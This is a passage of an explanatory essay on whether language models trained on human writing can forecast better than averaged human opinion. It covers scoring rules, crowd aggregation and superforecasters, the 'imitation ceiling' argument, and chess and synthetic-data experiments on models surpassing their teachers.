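# Can AI trained on human writing forecast better than the average of human opinion?

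## What is being compared: forecasts, scores and kinds of average

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, for example a 70% chance that a named prime minister leaves office before 1 January. Governments, central banks and investors need such forecasts and have mostly got them from people. In the 2020s researchers began to ask for them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that people wrote, so people dispute whether their forecasts can be better than an average of what people think. The dispute is partly about how the models work and partly about the word "average", since there are several ways to average human opinion and they differ a good deal in accuracy.

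Forecasters use numbers because words are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context. Questions must also be precise enough for an outsider to settle afterwards. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and a question about the country's future score in a named annual index as an example of a good one.

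### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score for one forecast is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the mean over many questions. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

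Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 95% instead worsens the expected score to about 0.18, and reporting 60% worsens it to 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and some natural-looking rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability a person gave to whatever happened. Someone who rightly believes that a die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six would average 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by saying one in six. Metaculus builds its own scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The log score is also proper but penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009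 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not.

Brier scores from different studies are not always on the same scale. Some psychologists add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, used the 0-to-1 version. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found raw Brier scores hard to explain to outsiders, and in March 2026 it switched the leaderboard to the Brier Index, which it described in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Higher is better on this index. According to the research group Epoch AI, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is maximally wrong. Apart from a correction for the difficulty of the questions, the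 index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, so a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 60% on four days in ten and 10% on the others, and sees rain at exactly those rates, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates likelier cases from less likely ones. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, measured both in a large group of volunteers and found that calibration was good overall but poor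 at the extreme. When volunteers said they were 100% certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

### How a forecasting system is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, websites, news and computer code. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to give that token a higher probability. This improves the same log score, applied to text instead of events. A model with only this training imitates human writing. Given the words "the chance of a recession next year is", it continues with the sorts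 of figures people have written after such words, about as often as people wrote them.

The models that the public uses have had further training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, and reward it for solving mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check. This last method also works for forecasts. In outcome training, the model states probabilities on questions with known answers and gets a reward based on, say, its Brier score. The reward depends on whether the event happened, not on what people said about it.

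A model's knowledge stops at the date when its developers stopped collecting text, so most forecasting systems add a search tool. An ordinary program, called a scaffold, runs the whole procedure. In one set-up that Karger and colleagues tested, which is typical of the early ones, a model writes queries for a news service, discards the irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. The forecasting model then receives the summaries with instructions for reasoning step by step. Another of their set-ups puts each question to three models, using three different prompts written by expert forecasters, and combines the nine answers into one. A published score therefore measures a whole system, and two systems that use the same model can score differently.

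### The human yardsticks, roughly from easiest to hardest

The easiest benchmark to beat is the average member of the public, whose score is the mean of all respondents' individual scores. Not all studies calculate it this way. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers, and gave each of them 20 questions out of a pool of 200. They scored the median of the 40 or more answers to each question. Their "public" is therefore a crowd, and a crowd usually does better than its typical member because individual errors partly cancel.

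Comparing AI with people who choose to forecast means comparing it with a group that is, on average, better informed than the general public. To enter the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Nearly two thirds had postgraduate training, and 83% were men. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants in the same tournament, found that they were above the general population in intelligence and political knowledge.

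Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, uses a Peer score to compare each forecaster with the others. The score is the mean difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on any question always add up to zero, so a positive total over many questions means that a forecaster has done better than the site's average participant.

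A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one. The simplest methods are the mean and the median, but hardly any serious platform uses either without adjustments. Metaculus's Community Prediction is a weighted median of each person's latest forecast, which gives newer forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. It can differ considerably from a plain mean when there is fresh news on a question.

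*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also gives more weight to people with good track records and then extremizes, which means pushing the combined figure away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. Extremizing helps when members of the crowd hold different pieces of evidence. The gain from these adjustments varies a lot. Tetlock and colleagues credit better statistics with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging in their tournament. A Metaculus model, since retired, weighted and recalibrated each user, and on questions that resolved in 2021 it scored 0.107 against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

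A market price comes from people who trade instead of stating probabilities. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The crowd is whoever puts up money (on some sites, play money), and those who stake more move the price more. The evidence that markets forecast better than polls is mixed, though markets are commonly ranked above any poll. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls on 261 events. Prices beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But according to a 2023 review by Mellers and colleagues, the best polls, combined by the best algorithms, often matched or beat the markets. ForecastBench uses "market" more loosely, grouping Metaculus questions with those from real exchanges such as Polymarket, although nobody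 trades on Metaculus.

### Superforecasters, alone and in groups

The two hardest benchmarks come from the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2005 he published a book on a long study that collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models, and the book became famous for comparing them to chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that the study had offered the experts anonymity and no competition, so it measured how people normally forecast and gave little evidence of how well they could.

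A contest followed in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had five university teams compete to forecast events such as naval clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won using volunteer forecasters. After the first year it picked the best 2%, sixty people, called them superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve. Some experts the project had consulted thought these people had been lucky and would fall back towards the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy two years in a row.

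*Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that on a fair comparison the amateurs' lead over professional intelligence analysts with access to secrets was 10% and not statistically significant. A popular version of the story leaves out this caveat and says that the amateurs beat the analysts.

The project also tested whether forecasters do better alone or together. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone, some to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some to teams of up to 25 who could argue and share news. The teams were the most accurate and the isolated forecasters the least, even though there was a good argument for keeping forecasters apart, since independent errors cancel in an average and groups can talk themselves into the same mistake. This ranking held in all four years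 of the tournament, and Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from teams or markets at roughly 10%.

In the second year, with scores on the doubled scale, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in the last. Untrained team members averaged 0.38 and 0.16, and superforecasters averaged 0.25 and 0.07. Teams did not always do better. One question was whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters had gradually lowered their estimate from an initial 20% when, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

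An individual superforecaster is a person with a long and unusually good record, scored like any other individual. But the well-known figures describe individuals in elite teams, where colleagues could check their forecasts. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The tournament could not establish how well the same people would have done alone and without being called superforecasters.

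The last standard of comparison is a group of superforecasters. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them and gave them nine days. Each first worked alone on 20 questions. About halfway through, they could read and discuss one another's reasoning and take on more questions. The published score is for the median forecast on each question, taken from an average of eight people and sometimes only three. The score therefore benefits from selection, discussion and averaging. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected in the comments that comparing one model with this group is unfair, and that a single model should be compared with a single superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd.

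### What "better than average" would mean

Even on a single question, whether a program beats human forecasters can depend on which average it is compared with. Suppose three people give an event 40%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.153. The mean of their forecasts, 66.7%, scores 0.111, and the median, 70%, scores 0.09. A program that said 65% would score 0.1225. Its makers could truthfully say that it beat the average human, although it did worse than both the mean and the median forecast.

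Real gaps are similar in size. In the first ForecastBench survey, the public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' scored 0.096. The gap between superforecasters and market prices looks smaller and is less certain. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's resolved market questions, puts the superforecaster median 0.017 ahead of the market price, but the test behind that result does not correct for the hundreds of other comparisons it made.

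Press accounts can blur these distinctions. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), gives Brier Index figures of 68.9 for "the typical superforecaster" and 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast. ForecastBench scores the median forecast of each human group, so 68.9 seems to be the score of a panel of specialists who had conferred, and 62.8 that of a crowd of about fifty people. A typical member of either group would probably do worse than the group's median forecast.

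"The average of human opinion" literally means the crowd forecast, which is made by averaging people's opinions. Beating the average member of the public is much easier, and a plain median of amateurs' forecasts usually does it. A claim to beat a busy market's price is different, because it implies that the system had information or made an inference that people with money at stake had missed. A system could also do worse than the superforecasters' median and still beat the average of human opinion in every other sense.

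## The argument that imitation sets a ceiling

People who say that a language model cannot forecast better than the average of human opinion seldom spell out why. As a list of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Training teaches a model to match text that people wrote.
2. The forecasts in that text are people's opinions.
3. Matching opinions gives, at best, their average.
4. Nothing that developers add afterwards changes this.

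An article in Fast Company Middle East described language models as designed to give the most predictable and consensual response, and offered this as one reason they might predict well. Imitation could both help models forecast well and keep them from beating the crowd, since a crowd forecast is already hard to beat.

### Felin and Holweg's case

Two business scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), give one of the fullest published defences of the ceiling in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that a language model has access to truth only through how often people have written something. Training makes the model good at predicting the next word, so it reproduces whatever people have written most often. Felin and Holweg think models get things right only because, on most subjects, people have written true things more often than false ones.

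They ask the reader to imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written up to then. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, including Aristotle, Ptolemy's geometry, and centuries of textbooks repeating them. The geocentric system also predicted the movements of the planets quite well. Copernicus's work would be included but heavily outnumbered. If asked about Galileo's view, the model would call it delusional. Its answers would be more favourable about astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had endorsed in popular writings.

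Felin and Holweg use the history of flight to argue that giving more weight to experts would not help. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought powered flight impossible. After Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in public in 1903, the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and had built a wind tunnel to measure how wings of different shapes behaved, which gave them data nobody had recorded before. Felin and Holweg hold that people make discoveries this way, by acting on a belief that the existing evidence does not support, and that a system built to fit past data cannot do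 the same.

Felin and Holweg also consider some engineering remedies, such as having a model draw on a chosen set of documents, combining several models, or building a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of a network handle different inputs. They argue that the output still reflects what somebody has already said.

Felin and Holweg focus more on discovery and business strategy than on forecasting, and they grant that prediction from past data works well for routine decisions. But they conclude that AI "cannot causally map and project into or anticipate the future", which would cover most of the questions in a forecasting tournament. Part of their evidence is that models did badly on well-known reasoning puzzles after small changes in the wording. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and Felin and Holweg limit their claims to AI as it was then.

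The flight example counts less against a forecaster than against an inventor. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose it with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are merely early. Forecasters are scored over many questions. If a hundred inventors announce machines that experts call impossible, and three succeed, a forecaster who gives each machine a 3% chance has a Brier score of 0.029, where lower is better. One who gives each a 90% chance scores 0.79. To beat the first forecaster, someone has to pick out the three, and an inventor's confidence is little help because the other 97 have it too. In the story of 1633, the imaginary model does no better than the opinion of its day and worse than Galileo. That result fits a ceiling at the average, but the story assumes that the model can only repeat the majority view.

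### A test on live ventures

Felin and Holweg single out the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar as someone who expects too much of AI. In the autumn of 2025, he and two colleagues ran a test with Felin and Holweg's view as the opposing hypothesis (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*). They used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody knew how much each would collect. All had started after the models' training data ended. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The projects were then ranked by number of wins. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers. Three people with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as investment banking and consulting ranked all 30 projects on camera, without tools.

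The measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The three experts scored from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best expert could be luck (p = 0.063), though its lead over the managers almost certainly was not (p = 0.001). The managers' combined forecast also relied on little more than one judgment per comparison. The managers did find the big successes, as their top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best expert's choices.

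Csaszar and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the sceptics. A Kickstarter campaign is short, the information was standardised, and the outcome depends on what thousands of consumers like, so predicting it may not require new theories. A model trained on human writing may also be unusually well placed to guess what people will pay for. The result is evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have read, since nobody had written about these ventures when training ended. But it cannot settle whether a model can outdo its own sources, because the managers were not the people whose writing the models had learned from.

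### One imitator read in three ways

The premise that matching opinions gives their average is ambiguous even for a perfect imitator. Suppose ten people have written down the chance of some event. Four wrote 50%, three wrote 80% and three wrote 90%. Given the words "the chance of this is", a perfect imitator assigns a probability of 0.4 to "50%" and 0.3 to each of the other two answers. Someone still has to turn this distribution over answers into a forecast.

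| How the forecast is taken | Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer drawn at random | 50%, 80% or 90% | 0.115 on average | 0.535 on average |
| Mean of many random answers | 71% | 0.084 | 0.504 |
| The most likely answer | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A single random answer is, on average, as good as the forecast of a randomly chosen member of the group. The mean of many answers is the crowd forecast. The most likely answer is the most common opinion, which may be better or worse than either. In this example, the most common opinion is the worst of the three if the event happens and the best if it does not. People write 50% when they mean they have no idea, so the most common opinion can contain very little information.

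Felin and Holweg mention in a footnote that a program can always pick the most likely next word or choose in other ways, and that a setting called temperature changes how it chooses. They do not pursue the point, but in forecasting, this choice determines which human benchmark the imitator will match. The transcendence theorems, a later set of mathematical results, show when such a choice lets an imitator outperform every person it learned from.

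### Why a crowd beats its average member

The gap between the first two rows of the table is no accident of the numbers. Let *n* people give forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, let *m* be their mean, and let *o* be the outcome, 1 or 0. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from their forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring gives

(*fᵢ* − *o*)² = (*fᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*fᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *o*) + (*m* − *o*)².

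Now average over all *n* people. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean and those below it add up to zero. What remains is

mean individual Brier score = Brier score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

The variance cannot be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the outcome and however bad the individual forecasts are.

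Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. For each event, one person says 50%, one says 70% and one says 90%, and each person gives each figure once. Each person's mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.117. The average of the three forecasts is 70% every time, so its mean squared error is 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. An imitator that only averaged these three people's forecasts would therefore be more accurate than any of them.

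The rotation matters because if the same person had said 90% all three times, that person would have scored 0.01 and easily beaten the crowd. The identity guarantees that the crowd beats its average member, but not that it beats its best one.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that groups of language models also usually outscore single models. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?*, Tetlock attributes this to models, like people, erring in different directions.

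Averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares, such as the experts' error about flight in 1903. Suppose the same three people all become 20 points more pessimistic and say 30%, 50% and 70%. Their average individual score worsens to 0.277 and the crowd's to 0.25. Averaging still improves their score by the same 0.027, but it does not reduce the error they share. Adding more people of the same kind would not help much. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can at most halve the typical squared error, even with a million people.

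Groups of models have the same problem. In the Kickstarter test, the rankings from most versions of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 or higher, partly because those versions were right about the same projects. Combining all 20 models gave a worse ranking than the best model alone. The best pair scored 0.77 and the best single model scored 0.74, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

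### Adding up evidence instead of averaging it

Averaging is a good way to deal with noise. If five people measure a table and get slightly different lengths, the mean is a sensible answer. But forecasters often disagree because each knows something the others do not. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) treats this as a different problem from measurement error. When forecasters rely on very different information, even the best weighted average of their forecasts is underconfident.

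Suppose an event starts at even odds and five people each find one independent clue. Each clue is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it is not, so each person moves from 50% to 60%. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated and average 60%. But someone who saw all five clues would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, which gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If 88% is the right probability, the average is much too cautious. A forecaster who reports 88% can then expect a Brier score of 0.10, while one who reports the average can expect a worse score of 0.18.

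This argument for extremizing depends on the clues being separate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have to forecast whether tomorrow's flip will come up heads. An expert who has seen one flip come up heads should give heads a probability of two thirds. If both experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be two thirds, but if they saw different flips that both came up heads, it should be three quarters. Each expert forecasts two thirds in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how far to extremize.

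In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) built a statistical model in which the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Forecasts from a team that works closely together need little extremizing, while forecasts from people with widely different sources need a lot.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked what a method can guarantee when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. They start from the prior, the forecast someone would make with no special information. The largest possible gain over the prior comes from knowing everything the experts know. With five experts, following one at random captures at least 20% of that gain on average. Taking the mean raises the guarantee to about 34%, and moving the mean away from a known prior by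 a suitable factor raises it to about 41%.

These figures hold only if each additional piece of information is worth less than the one before, a condition that Neyman and Roughgarden define precisely. In their counterexample, two experts each see one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and an event happens only if the bits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, so the average is 50% and extremizing doesn't improve it, even though anyone who saw both bits would know the answer.

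Forecasting platforms often push the crowd forecast away from 50%, but in theory they should push it away from the prior, which can be in the opposite direction. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time in comparable cases, and five people with separate clues each say 10%. Pushing away from 50% gives a figure below 10%, although all five clues make the event more likely. Starting from the 5% prior and multiplying the odds once for each clue gives 69%. This calculation assumes that everybody started from the same 5% and weighed their clue correctly. If they were overconfident, or had all read the same newspaper, extremizing would make the forecast worse.

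Human writing can therefore contain the material for a better forecast than the average of the opinions in it, but an imitator does not automatically use that material. A perfect imitator of the five people who started at even odds would still forecast 60%, because that is what they wrote. Getting to 88% takes either a formula applied to their answers or a model that reads the five clues and weighs them itself.

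### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

The premise that training teaches a model to match human text is true of the first stage of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so people are wrong to infer, as they often do, that the model needs to be no cleverer than the writers.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever writes the page can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write 8,633. A model that has read as far as "8,633" must find the factors to predict what comes next, and with large enough primes no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Other text is hard to predict because it depends on events. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news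 story depends on what happened that day, which may have surprised everyone. Authors may also have spent hours on a passage that the model has to predict one word at a time.

A writer makes mistakes without trying, but a model that predicts them has to work out what this particular writer is likely to get wrong. An observer who can do that may well know the right answer too. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. He also argues that because the task is harder than being a human, it would be surprising if models came to think the way humans do.

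In a published reply, a critic accepted that the task has no cap at human intelligence but argued that a task's difficulty shows little about what a system will learn from it. People try to predict lottery numbers, and nobody infers from this that they can. A model has limited capacity, which it would waste by guessing random slips, and the easiest way to predict somebody's systematic errors may be to reproduce the thinking behind them, which would make the model more like a human. The critic also argued that "harder than being a human" has no clear meaning, because human brains constantly predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly has no cap at human intelligence either. On this view, finding out what models can do requires looking at their design, data and limits. Yudkowsky answered that he was mainly disputing the claim that imitation cannot make a model smarter than its sources,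 which the critic also rejects.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* addresses the same premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Likewise, training on the next word shapes a model without determining how it reaches an answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how the model predicts where a line of text will break and found that it tracks its position in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating them. Although this task is literally next-word prediction, the method is nothing like looking up which word most often follows another. The example counts against the idea that models only tally frequencies, though tracking line lengths is very different from forecasting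 an election.

These arguments remove a reason to think that a model trained on human writing can't forecast better than humans. They do not show that any particular model does, and a model could be excellent at predicting what people write about the future and still be poor at predicting the future.

### Events, search and later training

The forecasts in human text are opinions, as the argument says, but the text also records the results. A newspaper archive contains pundits' views from October and the election result from November. Company reports, weather records and league tables are mostly about what happened. A model trained on this text can learn how often incumbents lose or projects overrun, whatever commentators believed at the time.

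A model can also learn how reliable people's forecasts are. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, volunteers who said early on that they were certain were right about 70% of the time. Repeating their 100% would give an expected Brier score of 0.30. Someone who had read the forecasts and the outcomes could say 70% instead and expect 0.21, without knowing anything more about the questions.

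The writing in the 1633 thought experiment would include measurements as well as opinions. Tycho Brahe wrote about astrology, but he also left the best measurements of planetary positions of his time, and Johannes Kepler used them to work out that planets move in ellipses around the sun. A model that had to predict the next entry in a table of Mars's positions would do better with Kepler's theory than with Ptolemy's, no matter how many textbooks taught Ptolemy's. Training might not lead the model to such a theory, though, and the model might still give the majority view if asked about Galileo.

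*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a real model of this kind, trained only on text from before 1931. The researchers measured its surprise at New York Times descriptions of historical events, meaning how low a probability it gave to the words. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, surprise climbs steeply after 1930, peaks for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off. Later history is harder for the model to predict, but it would also be harder for a person from 1930. Without forecasts that people made in 1930 about the same events, we cannot tell from this curve whether the model was better or worse than the opinion of its time. It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training text, because modern additions can slip into old books.

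The remaining premise is that nothing added after the initial training makes a difference. Felin and Holweg are right that a model with a search tool still works from things people have said. But many of those things are reports of recent events, and a forecaster who has read them can correct an opinion that was reasonable last week. The remedies they discuss don't include outcome training, which conflicts directly with the premise because a model gets a worse reward for repeating a mistaken consensus than for departing from it in the right direction.

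## Experiments that compare a model with the people it learned from

To test the ceiling directly, researchers need training data from people whose skill they can measure. Most of the web is unsuitable because nobody has scored the people who wrote it. Chess is an exception. The free website Lichess gives every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and it publishes its members' games.

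### A chess model stronger than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used these games to test whether a model trained only to imitate players can outplay all of them. They say a model "transcends" the people who produced its training data if its average reward is higher than the best individual's, so beating the average person is not enough. In chess, the reward for a move could be the chance of winning after it.

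Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes an ideal imitator with unlimited data. All the experts face the same range of positions, every position can turn up in training, and an expert picked uniformly at random supplies the move in each one. The imitator then learns an even mixture of the experts' habits. Their Proposition 1 is that sampling from this mixture never achieves transcendence. Drawing a move from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and playing that expert's move, so the expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

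Changing the temperature removes this obstacle. At temperature *τ*, a program usually raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the mixture unchanged, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the most likely move. According to Proposition 2, low-temperature sampling beats the best expert exactly when always playing the most likely move does. That move has the most support among the experts, so the imitator is in effect taking a majority vote.

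Suppose three players face the same three positions. Each blunders in a different position and finds the best move in the other two. Every player is right two times out of three, and so is an imitator that samples from the mixture of their moves. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of the best move rises from 67% to 94%. Near zero, the imitator plays the majority's move, which is the best one in all three positions. But if all three players had made the same blunder in one position, the imitator would have repeated it.

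Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures also work in two special cases. In one, a single expert always knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. In the other, each expert has mastered a different kind of position and plays at random elsewhere.

The researchers trained three models, each with only 50 million adjustable numbers, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data were strings of characters recording the moves and the result, with no board, no rules and no ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

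At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. On this rating scale, a player 450 points stronger than an opponent should score about nine points out of ten. At ordinary temperatures, neither model surpassed the players it had learned from, as Proposition 1 predicts.

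The gain came from a few important moves, while most moves made little difference. In 100 games played by the weakest model at low temperature, Stockfish's estimate of its winning chances averaged 2.15 percentage points higher than with ordinary sampling. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

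The third model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays much like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random slips. As evidence, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the weaker players' games. Their measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and three models are too few to settle the explanation. The explanation does fit the theory, because a vote needs people who make different mistakes. The chess models became more reliable at choosing moves that people already knew, and Zhang and colleagues deny that their results show a model finding solutions that no human expert could.

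### What the training data must contain

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways to outdo a group of teachers, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". To control what each teacher knew, they built an artificial world by taking a real network of facts about people, places and occupations and replacing the names with invented ones, so that no model could have read about them. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences about the facts.

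In the denoising test, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. A vote among people who are usually wrong can succeed here because their wrong answers differ. For example, twenty experts might name the right town while the other eighty split their votes among dozens of wrong ones. A yes-or-no forecast has only one wrong answer, so if 80% of forecasters choose it, the vote is wrong.

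Skill selection doesn't require independent errors. It can work even if most non-experts share a misconception, as long as the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 20% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 55% over both subjects. If each writes half the text on each subject, an imitator sampling at temperature 1 also gets 55%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% at the same temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to the second case, because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to supply each answer.

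Abreu and colleagues derived a condition for two experts. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their expected rewards on a question, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the probabilities that text on that question comes from the first or the second, then a model that imitates them can beat both only if (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*g*₁ − *g*₂), averaged over the test questions, is greater than zero. This means that the expert who writes more about a question must, on balance, be the one who answers it better. In their experiment, experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could train a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Text about politics may not meet this condition, because the commentators who write most about an election are not necessarily the ones who forecast it best.

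Skill generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a question may ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knows only who founded the company and another knows only where that person was born. Abreu and colleagues gave a model with about a billion parameters 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, because a single expert could then answer each step.

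Generalization is the closest of the three to a forecasting problem in which several people each hold one clue, and it was the hardest for the model. But that model was tiny compared with those of 2026, which routinely write out their reasoning. Abreu and colleagues point out that their framework leaves out skill discovery, where a model learns to do something none of its teachers could do alone or together.

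### Neuroscientists against models

Predicting research results is closer to forecasting than choosing a chess move or naming an invented birthplace, because nobody knows the result of an experiment before it is run. In the other two tasks, some teacher already knows the right answer. Scientists are a natural group to compare with the models because they wrote the literature the models learned from.

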